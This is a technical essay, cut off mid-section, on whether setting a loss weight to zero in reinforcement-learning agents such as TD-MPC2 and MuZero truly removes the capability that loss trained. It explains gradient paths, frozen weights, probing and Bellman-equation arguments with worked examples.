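# Does removing a loss term from a learned agent remove the capability it trained?

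## What does an ablation that removes a loss term claim to show?

An ablation study removes one part of a system and measures how performance changes. Machine-learning researchers often use this method on agents, which are programs that choose actions in an environment. Training an agent usually combines several objectives. For example, an agent may learn to predict its next observation as well as to collect reward. To find out what the prediction objective contributes, researchers remove it, train the agent again from scratch and compare the two scores. If the score falls by a tenth, they may conclude that prediction accounted for a tenth of the agent's performance.

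This reading assumes that the retrained agent can no longer predict. But in many current designs, the remaining objectives also train the part of the network that makes predictions, so the assumption needs to be checked case by case.

### An agent with five components

*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) builds an agent that controls a simulated robot using five neural networks. The encoder $h$ turns the current observation $s_t$ into a list of numbers, the latent state $z_t = h(s_t)$. The dynamics module $d$ takes the latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state, $\hat z_{t+1} = d(z_t, a_t)$. The other three networks, called heads, take latent states as input. The reward head predicts the immediate reward, the value head predicts the total reward still to come, and the policy head proposes an action. *EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same design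 but with several dynamics modules instead of one. Its agent learns from less experience than any earlier agent on two standard sets of control tasks.

The dynamics module is this agent's world model in the narrow sense, the part that predicts how the environment responds to actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) defines such a module more generally as a probability distribution $p_\theta(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$ over the next latent state. Prediction has a definite job in the agent, because the agent plans with it. A planner proposes sequences of $H$ actions, runs each one through the dynamics module, and scores it by

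$$\sum_{u=0}^{H-1} \gamma^u R(\hat z_{t+u}, a_{t+u}) + \gamma^H V(\hat z_{t+H}),$$

where $R$ and $V$ are the reward and value heads and $\gamma$, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. A poor dynamics module yields poor scores for the candidate plans, and so poor actions.

To train the networks, the designers need a number that falls as the predictions improve. They build it by adding up loss terms:

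$$L = w_{\text{dyn}} L_{\text{dyn}} + w_{\text{rew}} L_{\text{rew}} + w_{\text{val}} L_{\text{val}}.$$

In TD-MPC2, $L_{\text{dyn}}$ is the squared distance between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder computes from the next observation. The other two terms compare predicted reward and predicted value with their targets. The policy head has a separate objective, which changes only that head. The coefficients $w$ are the loss weights. Papers also use "weights" for the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the five networks.

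For each parameter, training computes a gradient, which is how fast $L$ would change if that parameter moved slightly, and then moves the parameter a small step in the direction that lowers $L$. A loss term can change a parameter only if there is a gradient path between them, meaning that the parameter was used to compute the term and nothing along the way blocks the gradient. Designers sometimes block it on purpose with a stop-gradient, which passes a value forward unchanged but lets no gradient back. When several loss terms have paths to the same parameter, their gradients are added together, each multiplied by its loss weight. Setting $w_{\text{dyn}}$ to zero removes one contribution from that sum and leaves the others.

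In most designs, the prediction heads share an encoder. *FlowMPC* (2026) describes two versions of an agent. In one, the world model works directly on the environment's state, and the prediction heads share no learned encoder. In the other, the heads all read the same encoded state, so the losses for dynamics, reward, value and imitation of demonstrated actions jointly train the encoder. Removing the dynamics loss from the second version would still leave the other three losses training the encoder.

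It is less obvious that the reward and value losses share the dynamics module. Like earlier agents in this family, the agent of Evers and colleagues trains its reward and value heads on latent states that the dynamics module has rolled forward, as well as on states directly from the encoder. A wrong reward prediction three steps ahead may come from the reward head or from the dynamics module. Hansen and colleagues optimise the encoder, dynamics, reward and value components jointly, so training on that error adjusts both the reward head and the dynamics module.

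### From lesions to loss terms

The word ablation comes from physiology. From 1815 the French physiologist Pierre Flourens destroyed parts of the brains of living rabbits and pigeons and recorded which abilities the animals lost. They lost balance and coordination when he removed the cerebellum, and perception and judgment when he removed the cerebral hemispheres. The psychologist Karl Lashley later used the term equipotentiality for the apparent capacity of intact brain tissue to carry out functions that had depended on destroyed tissue. An animal that still performs a task after a lesion may therefore be using a different part of its brain.

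Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, brought the term "ablation" into the field in a 1974 tutorial on speech-understanding systems. Engineers had built every component of those systems but could not tell from the design how much each one contributed to overall performance. They could find out by removing one component at a time, provided the system still ran without it, even if less well.

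Researchers now use "ablation" for at least three operations. An inference-time ablation disables part of a trained network while it runs, with no further training. Li and Janson (2024) specify in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* that the experimenter changes the value of the chosen component and holds the rest of the model fixed. Deleting a component means removing a module, such as a dynamics module, from the agent's design and usually training the smaller agent from scratch. A loss ablation keeps every network, with the same number of parameters, but sets one loss weight to zero during training.

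Retraining a network after an ablation changes what the ablation measures. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with 94.6 percent accuracy and then silenced its hidden units one by one. Accuracy fell by 44.5 percentage points when they silenced one unit and by 1.4 when they silenced another. They also damaged a much larger image classifier, VGG-19, and then retrained it. A single episode of retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, even with up to 80 percent of the filters in one layer gone. The drop before retraining reflects how far the finished network relied on the missing part, whereas the drop that remains afterwards reflects how well the network can do without it. A loss ablation can only measure the second, since the agent has had a whole training run in which to compensate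 for the missing loss.

### The usual inference

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026), a tutorial for beginning researchers, explains the standard interpretation of an ablation. In the leave-one-out design, the researcher removes one component from the full system and reruns it, and the difference between the two results "measures" that component's contribution. Researchers can also start from a baseline and add components one at a time, or replace a component with a simpler counterpart. The tutorial's examples of components include a custom loss, a network architecture and a data augmentation method.

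Applied to a loss term, the leave-one-out reading has four steps:

1. The researchers set the weight of one loss term to zero and retrain the agent.
2. The retrained agent therefore lacks the capability that the term trained.
3. The agent's score changes.
4. The size of the change measures what the capability was worth.

Anyone can confirm the zero weight by reading the training code, and the score is measured, but the absence of the capability is only inferred, and the argument's final step depends on that inference. The inference is at least partly safe when a module is deleted, because a deleted module computes nothing, though another part of the network may learn the same function. If only the loss term is removed, the module still runs at every step and may still be learning.

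Suppose the five-component agent scores 800 points with its dynamics loss and 760 without it. The usual reading, that prediction contributes 40 points, assumes that removing the loss removed the agent's ability to predict. But the reward and value losses also train the dynamics module, and they might have kept its predictions nearly as good as before. In that case, the 40 points measure only the effect of training the module less directly, and an agent that could not predict might score 300. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish these cases. A difference of zero would be just as ambiguous, since the agent might not need prediction or might still be able to predict without the dynamics loss.

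Krishnamachari does caution that a clean ablation does not show that the component would help on another benchmark, that the components are independent of one another, or that removing any further component would do harm. These cautions are sensible, but they all presuppose that the removal succeeded. Experimental psychologists call the missing measurement a manipulation check, which tests whether the intervention changed what it was meant to change. For the five-component agent, the obvious check is to measure how well the retrained dynamics module predicts.

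### A model of infant exploration

*A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* (Spisak, Tcaci Popescu and colleagues, 2025), a developmental robotics paper, makes the inference explicitly, and its network is small enough to trace every gradient path by hand. The paper simulates a classic experiment in which a ribbon ties one of an infant's limbs to a mobile above the crib. Infants of five to six months soon move the connected limb more than the others. The simulated infant has five inputs (the activity of its four limbs and the feedback from the mobile), eight hidden units, and 601 outputs (600 muscle commands and a prediction of the feedback that the movement will produce).

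Prediction drives exploration in this model. A table records how interesting each range of activity is for each limb. If the squared prediction error exceeds 0.1, the model counts the result as a surprise and sets that range's interest to 1, the maximum; otherwise the interest falls by 0.1. The training objective adds three losses with equal weight: the prediction error, the distance between current activity and the most interesting activity, and the distance between current activity and a resting baseline.

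Spisak and colleagues ablate the prediction loss by disconnecting it, so that it changes no parameters. They write that the result shows how the model works when "it cannot predict the effects of its actions". Across 20 simulated infants in each of two conditions, the ablated model fails completely to tell the connected limb from the others. They conclude that prediction is an essential component of the model, and suggest that real infants may use a similar mechanism.

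We can check whether the description fits by using the layer sizes to count the parameters in each part of the network and the loss formula to see which terms can train them, if we treat the mobile's feedback as a fixed target.

| Loss term | Hidden layer (48 parameters) | Muscle outputs (5,400 parameters) | Prediction output (9 parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction (disconnected) | path | no path | path |
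| Exploration | path | path | no path |
| Baseline activity | path | path | no path |

The two remaining losses still train the hidden layer that feeds the prediction output, but they don't update the output's own nine parameters, which stay at their random starting values. The exploration loss depends on past prediction errors only through a yes-or-no comparison with the threshold, and no gradient passes through that comparison. So the output is very probably a bad predictor, and the description is roughly right, at least about the output.

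It is less clearly right about the network as a whole. In one of the two conditions, the mobile responds in proportion to the movement of the connected limb, so the best available forecast is the intended activity of that limb, which the network already computes in order to move. The ablated model lacks a trained connection from that information to the prediction output. A probe, a small model fitted afterwards to read the feedback out of the hidden units, might well succeed. The paper reports only limb activity for this ablation, not prediction error, so it has no manipulation check for either the output or the hidden layer.

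The ablation also left the surprise mechanism running, as Spisak and colleagues point out, so the model's interest in each range of movement depended on the errors of an untrained output. By their account, once the ablated model happens on a surprising activity, it keeps exploring that range, with only random motor noise to vary its movements. An infant that could not predict at all would presumably have no such surprises. The model's failure to find the connected limb may therefore be due as much to these misleading surprises as to the lack of prediction. The paper also discusses an earlier model that has no predictor and reproduces the preference for the connected limb simply by repeating movements that produce an effect. Spisak and colleagues reply that such a model does not seem able to explain the burst of movement that infants sometimes show when the mobile stops responding, which is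 a reason to favour a model with prediction but does not come from the ablation.

### Three claims from one table

Readers can take the same row of an ablation table as support for three different claims. The most modest is that a given agent scores higher when trained with the loss term than without it. A loss ablation tests this claim directly, given enough training runs and a fair comparison. The infant study supports it well, since the prediction loss clearly helps the simulated infant find the connected limb, whatever the mechanism.

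A stronger claim is that the component matters, meaning that the agent does worse without that part of its network. A loss ablation is indirect evidence for this at best, because the part stays in place. In the infant model, the prediction output kept feeding the table of interest. Testing the component would require deleting it and deciding what should count as surprise in a model that makes no predictions. A loss can also matter even if the agent doesn't need the component. The loss may be useful mainly because it shapes a shared encoder, in which case its own output could be discarded after training with little effect on performance.

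People usually want to know whether the capability matters, that is, whether an agent that can predict does better than an otherwise similar agent that cannot. To show that it does, an experimenter has to establish that the ablated agent no longer had the ability anywhere in its network, and that the score did not change for some other reason. In the infant model, no gradient reaches the prediction output, so it is at least plausible that the agent lost the ability. There is no such assurance for the five-component agent, because gradients from its reward and value losses reach both the encoder and the dynamics module.

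## How can gradients from other objectives keep a component working?

Because the gradients of the separate losses add up, the chain rule can show exactly what a zero weight removes. Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of one component, such as the dynamics module, and $p$ for that component's output. If every loss depends on $\theta$ only through $p$, the chain rule splits each gradient into two factors: how the loss changes with the output, and how the output changes with the parameters. Adding the three losses of the five-component agent gives

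$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \left( w_{\text{dyn}} \frac{\partial L_{\text{dyn}}}{\partial p} + w_{\text{rew}} \frac{\partial L_{\text{rew}}}{\partial p} + w_{\text{val}} \frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}}{\partial p} \right) \frac{\partial p}{\partial \theta}.$$

The factor outside the bracket is the same for all three losses. Setting $w_{\text{dyn}}$ to zero removes the first term inside the bracket and leaves the other two, so the component keeps learning as long as the reward or value loss depends on its output. At any given parameter values, the remaining terms are the same as in the full agent. During training, however, the two agents' parameters diverge because their updates differ.

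*Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (Elich, Kirchdorfer et al., 2023) studies image networks that learn several tasks at once. It divides their parameters into two groups: shared parameters, which receive a gradient from every task, and task-specific parameters, which receive one only from their own task. Removing one task's loss stops the parameters specific to that task from learning, but only changes the direction in which the shared parameters move.

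*DiffGR00T* (2026) trains a humanoid robot's policy with the help of a learned world model. In one ablation, removing a term from the policy's objective left the success rate unchanged on three of four tasks. On the fourth, sitting down on a sofa, success fell from 65.0 to 50.0 percent but stayed above the reference policy's 48.3 percent. The paper attributes this remaining advantage to the gradient path and the other terms, which were still present. The 1.7-point gap is weak evidence for this explanation, and the other three tasks may not need the term.

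### Routes into a component

The encoder is the component that objectives most often share. *When does Self-Prediction help?* (Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of training one. In the auxiliary setup, gradients from both the prediction loss and the value loss reach the encoder. In the stand-alone setup, only those from the prediction loss do. If the prediction loss is deleted, the value loss still trains the encoder in the auxiliary setup, but the encoder stays random in the stand-alone setup. In the paper's analysis of linear networks, predicting the next latent state helps most alongside a value loss, whereas predicting the next observation gives better features when used alone. Experiments on small video games only partly supported this, but the analysis gives reason to expect that a loss term's measured benefit depends on what else trains the encoder.

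A loss that contains a stop-gradient can still train the encoder. The dynamics loss of Hansen and colleagues uses the encoder twice, on the observation from which the prediction starts and on the later observation that supplies the target. The stop-gradient blocks gradients only through the target, so the loss still trains the encoder through the starting observation.

A component also learns from any head that takes its output as input. MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, is an extreme case because it has no dynamics loss at all. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) trains all of MuZero's parameters jointly to match the reward, value and policy at each imagined step. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) points out that the dynamics function receives no other learning signal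 and never has to predict an observation or a hidden state. MuZero still plans with this function. Setting $w_{\text{dyn}}$ to zero in the five-component agent therefore produces something close to MuZero's successful design, which is a good reason not to assume that the resulting agent has no world model.

How far a head's errors travel depends on how the designers unroll the model. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022), which introduced the predecessor of TD-MPC2, encodes only the first observation of each training sequence and computes every later state by applying the dynamics module repeatedly:

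$$\hat z_3 = d(d(d(h(s_0), a_0), a_1), a_2).$$

The same dynamics parameters appear three times in this expression. Backpropagation through time, the standard way to differentiate such a chain, works backwards from the error at step three, adding one gradient contribution for each appearance before it reaches the encoder. In this agent, gradients from all three losses flow back along the whole chain.

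In *FlowMPC*, whether other losses can train the dynamics model depends on the version. The version that works directly on the environment's state applies its losses to single recorded transitions. Its reward head takes the recorded state as input, so the reward loss sends no gradient to the dynamics model, and removing the dynamics loss would leave that model untrained. The latent version unrolls the dynamics model across the planning horizon and applies the reward, value and imitation losses at every step, so gradients from those three losses would still reach the dynamics model if its own loss were removed.

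Gradients from other objectives can reach a dynamics model even without step-by-step unrolling. *Valdi* (2026) predicts a whole sequence of latent states at once with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from its input. The agent computes its reward and value losses on the denoised predictions and trains the encoder jointly with everything else, so gradients from both losses can still reach the dynamics model.

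A component that starts from pretrained weights already has some capabilities, so deleting a loss removes a source of further training but not what the component learned elsewhere. *LeanWAM* (2026) trains a robot controller with the help of a pretrained video model whose weights stay fixed. The training losses can still influence the video model's internal states, but deleting one leaves its weights unchanged. Removing the video model lowered success by 3.6 percentage points on 10,030 simulated episodes, and removing the supervision from recorded actions lowered it by 4.5. *LeanWAM* describes these as coupled ablations that test training pathways rather than single components, because each removal also takes out another training signal.

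The last route is through the training data and involves no gradient, so stop-gradients don't affect it. *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* (2025) describes how TD-MPC2 stores each episode in a replay buffer, a memory of past experience from which the agent then trains. *Learning Powerful Policies by Using Consistent Dynamics Model* (2019) describes earlier agents that likewise train their model on the transitions they gather while acting. Any loss that changes the agent's behaviour therefore changes the data from which every component learns. In *IQL-TD-MPC* (2023), for example, the policy loss changes only the policy's parameters. But if such an agent collects its own experience, a better policy takes it to different states, and the dynamics model then trains on those states.

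### Freezing weights does not block gradients

Freezing a component means keeping its parameters fixed during training. A component's output depends on its parameters and its input, and backpropagation can compute a derivative with respect to each. It uses the parameter derivative to update the component and the input derivative to carry the error back to earlier parts of the network. Freezing stops only the parameter update, so the error can still pass through the frozen component to those earlier parts.

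The machine-learning library PyTorch stores no gradient for frozen parameters but still backpropagates through them to any earlier trainable parameter, according to an answer in the PyTorch forum thread *Backpropagation with requires_grad=False*. Even when a network is completely frozen, PyTorch can compute a valid gradient for its input. *ZeroMAG* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) relies on this in a system for brain recordings, where losses on the output of a frozen decoder train the network that feeds it.

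*Dream to Control* (2019) introduced Dreamer, an agent that learns its policy from imagined experience. The world model stays fixed while the policy is learning, but the gradient of the estimated value still passes back through the learned dynamics to the actions, and from there to the policy. This training method would not work if the dynamics also blocked gradients.

Freezing an untrained module is therefore not enough to remove a capability in an ablation. Suppose a frozen module multiplies its input by 0.2, and a reward head needs the original quantity $x_1$ at the module's output. The reward loss cannot change the 0.2, but it can train the encoder to output $5x_1$, which the module turns into exactly $x_1$. PyTorch's "no-grad" mode is stricter. According to *Autograd mechanics*, PyTorch never records computations made in this mode for backpropagation, even if their inputs require gradients,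 so no gradient flows back through them.

### A two-variable example

A module with four parameters is enough to show what a loss ablation can leave behind. Let the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent, with mean zero and variance one, and let the next state be

$$s_1 = 0.5\,x_1, \qquad s_2 = 0.8\,x_2.$$

The dynamics module multiplies the inputs by a matrix, $p = Dx$, and all four entries of $D$ start at zero. The reward is $x_1$, and a fixed reward head returns $p_1$ as its prediction. Both losses are half squared errors with weight 1:

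$$L_{\text{dyn}} = \tfrac12 \mathbb{E}\left[(p_1 - s_1)^2 + (p_2 - s_2)^2\right], \qquad L_{\text{rew}} = \tfrac12 \mathbb{E}\left[(p_1 - x_1)^2\right].$$

The entry $D_{11}$, which multiplies $x_1$ in the first output, receives the gradient $D_{11} - 0.5$ from the dynamics loss and $D_{11} - 1$ from the reward loss. These gradients cancel at $D_{11} = 0.75$, so training ends with $p_1 = 0.75\,x_1$, which is wrong for both purposes. Only the dynamics loss trains the second output, which reaches the correct value, $p_2 = 0.8\,x_2$.

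A common score for such predictions is $R^2$, which is one minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the target. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The output $p_1$ predicts $s_1$ with a mean squared error of $0.25^2 = 0.0625$, and $s_1$ has a variance of 0.25, so the $R^2$ is 0.75.

If we remove the dynamics loss and train again from zero, the reward loss alone takes $D_{11}$ to 1, so $p_1 = x_1$, and the reward prediction becomes perfect. But $p_1$ is now always twice $s_1$, so its $R^2$ as a prediction of $s_1$ falls to 0. The second output stays at zero, so its $R^2$ as a prediction of $s_2$ is also 0. Multiplying $p_1$ by 0.5 recovers $s_1$ exactly, but no operation on $p$ can recover $s_2$, because the output doesn't depend on $x_2$. A researcher who saw only the equal scores might wrongly conclude that the ablation had removed both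 variables.

Reducing the loss weight is a different experiment from removing the loss. With weight $w$ on the dynamics loss, the first output settles at an $R^2$ of $1 - 1/(1+w)^2$, which falls smoothly from 0.75 at $w = 1$ to about 0.02 at $w = 0.01$. The second output reaches an $R^2$ of 1 for any positive weight, given enough training, and drops to 0 only when $w = 0$. Adam, the optimiser most often used for neural networks, makes this jump sharper. It divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradients, so a constant factor on the loss largely cancels out, a partial invariance that Elich and colleagues derive. For a part of the network that only one loss trains, a weight of 0.01 can therefore give almost the same training as a weight of 1.

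The starting values also matter, and in practice networks start from random weights. Suppose the second row of $D$ starts at 0.3 and $-0.2$. The reward loss does not depend on $p_2$, so these two weights never change, and the module ends up with $p_1 = x_1$ and $p_2 = 0.3\,x_1 - 0.2\,x_2$. The second output is now a worse forecast of $s_2$ than a constant would be, but the two outputs together still determine $s_2$ exactly, since $1.2\,p_1 - 4\,p_2 = 0.8\,x_2 = s_2$.

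| Training run | Output $p_1$ | Output $p_2$ | $R^2$ of the raw outputs for $s_1$, $s_2$ | $R^2$ of the best linear readout of $p$ for $s_1$, $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both losses, zero start | $0.75x_1$ | $0.8x_2$ | 0.75, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Reward loss only, zero start | $x_1$ | $0$ | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Reward loss only, random start | $x_1$ | $0.3x_1 - 0.2x_2$ | 0, −0.70 | 1, 1 |

### Trained, decodable and used

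These runs separate three properties that are often all called "learned". Information is trained into a component if the gradient of some loss shaped the weights that carry it. It is decodable if a new readout can recover it from the component's output. It is used if the agent's behaviour depends on it. After the ablation with random weights, the module's information about $s_1$ has all three properties. The reward loss trained it, and the reward head uses it to predict reward. The information about $s_2$ is decodable, but no loss trained it and nothing in the agent uses it. In the simulated infant of the previous section, the model used its prediction output to register surprise, although nothing had trained that output's own parameters.

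Random networks preserve much of their input. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) fitted linear readouts to image classifiers before any training. For images of large letters made up of small copies of other letters, readouts from the last convolutional layer identified either letter with more than 60 percent accuracy, compared with 4.3 percent for guessing. They then trained networks to recognise one feature of an image and ignore the rest. Training made the chosen feature easier to decode, unless it was already perfectly decodable, and made the others harder to decode than in the untrained network, though accuracy stayed above chance.

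Training may even reduce the total amount of input information that a layer preserves. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how well a linear readout could reconstruct each layer's input from its output, with trained and with random weights. Averaged across layers, the trained weights preserved less in 10 of 13 networks. The differences in $R^2$ ranged from −0.103 to +0.039, and three of the ten decreases were smaller than 0.01, which the paper treats as within the method's sensitivity. A successful readout from an ablated agent is therefore weak evidence that any remaining loss taught the agent to predict. The comparison has to include an untrained network, among other controls on the probe.

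Decodability also does not show that the agent relies on the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that a network's activations can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later computation accesses. An experimenter has to intervene on the network to test whether it uses the information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe has found and measures how the network's behaviour changes. Experiments with this method showed that a probe's performance need not correlate with how much the task depends on the information. The robot results in *LeanWAM* show a similar mismatch between decodability and performance. Training the video model further on robot data made its features more decodable on familiar kinds of data, but the controller succeeded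 less often than it did with the video model frozen.

### When the other losses weaken a feature

In the examples so far, the remaining losses have either preserved the information or left it alone, but they can also remove it. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) demonstrates this in a network small enough to measure each feature's contribution directly. The network compresses 16 input features into four hidden units and reconstructs all 16 from them. Each feature is present with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Two features, A and B, start out pointing in opposite directions in the hidden space. The length of B's column in the encoder matrix, initially 0.2000, measures how strongly B affects the hidden units.

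Samanta and colleagues first train the network to reconstruct its inputs and then to silence its B output, keeping the encoder fixed throughout. This makes the B output nearly useless for detecting B but leaves the hidden units unchanged. They then unfreeze the encoder and continue training 30 such networks in three separate branches, each for 5,000 steps. The first branch trains only the 15 other outputs, with B present in the inputs as usual. The second trains the same outputs on the same data, but with B set to zero in every input. The third trains only the B output, on its reconstruction error and the penalty that silences it.

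A linear probe and a more flexible probe built from decision trees measure what remains in the hidden units. Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random input containing B above a random input without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Branch | Length of B's encoder column | Linear probe | Tree probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the branches | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 |
| Other 15 outputs, B in the inputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 |
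| Other 15 outputs, B set to zero | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 |
| B output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 |

Training the other outputs almost eliminated B's contribution, even though no loss on the B output was active. The loss designed to silence B barely reduced it. The two branches that train the other outputs differ only in whether B appears in the inputs, so comparing them isolates the cause. The presence of B lowered the linear probe's score by 0.194, with a 95 percent interval of 0.180 to 0.209. The score also fell somewhat in the branch without B. B's column could not change there, but the other features' columns moved and altered the background against which the probe has to detect B.

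The explanation is interference. Since B is independent of the other features, it cannot help to reconstruct them, but it shares four hidden units with them and so disturbs their outputs. Samanta and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of the network, that the error on the other outputs is

$$L_{\text{other}}(v) = L_{\text{other}}(0) + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n}\, v^{\top} H v,$$

where $v$ is B's encoder column, $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance of B, $n$ is the number of outputs, and the matrix $H$ describes how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction in the hidden space. The added term is never negative. Gradient descent therefore shrinks any part of $v$ that the other outputs respond to and leaves the rest unchanged.

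Both effects occur in the two-variable module. With random starting weights, its reward loss is $\tfrac12(D_{11}-1)^2 + \tfrac12 D_{12}^2$. The second term penalizes any influence of $x_2$ on the reward prediction, and training drives it to zero. The second row of $D$ does not appear in the reward loss, so the information about $x_2$ survives there. In the autoencoder, the same four hidden units feed every output, so there are far fewer ways for B to persist without affecting other outputs.

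Even so, a faint trace of B remained. The tree probe still scored 0.718, while the linear probe was close to guessing. But when the experimenters added noise equal to a tenth of the typical size of the hidden activations, the tree probe's score fell to 0.506, also close to guessing.

The network is tiny and its data are artificial, and the paper does not claim that large models behave the same way. For agents, the most important limitation is that B is independent of the other features. If B were correlated with them, keeping part of it could help to reconstruct them, so the same losses might preserve that part. An agent's next state usually carries information about later rewards, so the reward and value losses may preserve the parts of a prediction that are relevant to reward while degrading the rest.

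## When will the remaining objectives rebuild the capability?

A gradient path lets the remaining losses train a component, but whether they restore a deleted capability depends on what the remaining task requires. If no agent can do the task well without predicting, every successful training run ends with an agent that can predict. Removing the prediction loss then affects how and how quickly the agent learns to predict more than whether it does. If an agent can succeed without predicting, the capability may not return.

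### Reward from values and predictions

For one capability, predicting reward, a short proof shows when a dedicated loss is unnecessary. The optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on. The Bellman equation splits this total into the immediate reward and the value of what follows:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[r \mid s,a] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right].$$

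Moving the last term to the other side gives the expected reward:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid s,a] = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right].$$

Now suppose that the latent state $z = h(s)$ determines the optimal action values, so that some function $Q(z,a)$ equals $Q^*(s,a)$. Suppose also that $z$ and $a$ determine the distribution of the next latent state $z'$. Then $z$ and $a$ are enough to compute the whole right-hand side:

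$$R(z,a) = Q(z,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z' \mid z,a}\left[\max_{a'} Q(z',a')\right] = \mathbb{E}[r \mid s,a].$$

For example, let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $Q(z,a) = 10$, and let the best value in the next state be 8 or 10 with equal probability. The expected reward must then be $10 - 0.9 \times 9 = 1.9$.

*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) proves this result, including for agents that must summarise a history of observations. A separate reward loss therefore adds no information to a representation that already satisfies the other two conditions. In the five-component agent, deleting the reward loss would leave the reward head untrained, but a subtraction could replace its output. Reward information would still enter training, because the targets of the value loss contain the observed rewards.

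The proof holds only at the optimum. If the learned values are wrong by up to $\varepsilon$, the reward recovered by subtraction can be wrong by up to $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$, even with perfect dynamics. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, values can be as high as 100. Value errors of 1, small on that scale, can then produce a reward error of 1.99, about twice the reward's range. A reward loss may therefore be very useful during training even if it is redundant by the end.

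The proof also needs both conditions. Predicting the next latent state is not enough, because an encoder that maps every state to the same latent state does this perfectly while keeping no information about the state. Predicting values alone is not enough either. Suppose one state yields a reward of 10 and ends the episode, while another yields a reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, both are worth 10, so an encoder trained only on values may merge them even though their rewards differ.

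The equation does not make the dynamics loss redundant in the same way. Given the action value and the reward, it determines only the next state's expected best value, so any two next states with the same value are interchangeable. This applies to the five-component agent without its dynamics loss and to MuZero, whose representation type Ni and colleagues list as "unknown".

Their experiments fit this asymmetry. They started from ALM(3), an agent for simulated robots that learns a reward model and plans three steps ahead. They removed the reward model and the multi-step predictions but kept a loss for predicting the next latent state. After 500,000 steps, averaged over 12 runs, the simpler agent matched ALM(3) on one of four tasks, beat it on two and did worse on the fourth, a humanoid. When they also removed the prediction loss, the agent did much worse on every task except the humanoid.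 On those three tasks, then, removing the prediction loss did more harm than removing the reward loss. But the first comparison changed several things at once, and scores alone do not show whether the encoder carried the reward information.

A second experiment used 20 grid-world tasks in which the agent receives a reward only for completing the task. Some agents first trained their encoder to predict rewards and next latent states, then froze it while learning values. Others trained everything jointly, without a reward-prediction loss. The jointly trained agents learned at least as fast as the others, and the theorem suggested they would.

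### Which distinctions a loss preserves

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, trains an encoder to predict its own later latent states instead of later images. On its own, this objective can be met by a useless encoder that gives every observation the same latent state. In *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) add a head that predicts a chosen quantity, such as reward. They prove that if the environment is deterministic and both losses reach zero, the encoder must give two observations different latent states whenever the chosen quantity differs between them, either now or after some sequence of actions.

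The proof is by contradiction. If the two observations had the same latent state, the head would predict the same quantity for both, and the dynamics module would predict the same next latent state after any given action. The same would hold at every later step. Since all these predictions are correct, the quantity could never differ, which contradicts the assumption.

Yu and colleagues tested this with images of zero to eight objects. Each action adds or removes an object, and the reward is 1 when there are exactly four. Images of two and three objects both have a reward of 0. But after two additions the first has four objects and the second has five, so the encoder has to tell them apart. It has to distinguish all nine counts for the same reason. The argument extends easily to value losses, although the experiment did not use them to train the encoder.

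| Losses that train the encoder | Counts that zero loss forces apart | Observed result |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics only | none | a single cluster |
| Reward only | 4 from the rest | three rough groups (0–2, 3–5, 6–8) |
| Reward and dynamics | all nine | nine clusters |
| Optimal state values only | five groups, by distance from 4 | not tested |
| Optimal action values only | all nine | not tested |

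Three objects and five objects are both one step from the reward, so state values cannot distinguish them. Action values can, because adding an object helps at three and hurts at five. The effect of deleting a dynamics loss therefore depends on how much information about the future the remaining losses already contain. With only a reward loss left, the encoder in this experiment lost most of its ability to count. Training it to predict action values accurately should have preserved that ability.

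The choice of auxiliary quantity also affects which details the latent states retain. When Yu and colleagues used reward as the target, a decoder trained on the latent states could not recover the objects' shapes, colours or positions. When they replaced the reward with 256 random linear functions of the image, the decoder recovered the positions and some of the colour and shape.

The theorem rules out some mergers but does not require any. In practice, the clusters sometimes spread out during training, and the published plots show them at their most compact. The reward-only run also needed a much lower learning rate, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. The finite-data version of the theorem guarantees only the distinctions that the recorded transitions reveal.

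### How many goals determine the dynamics?

Agents often learn to pursue several goals, and each goal adds another value function. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, ask when these values determine the environment's dynamics completely. For a goal $g$, let $M_g(s')$ be the reward for arriving in state $s'$ plus the discounted value of continuing from there. The Bellman equation then becomes

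$$Q_g(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, M_g(s').$$

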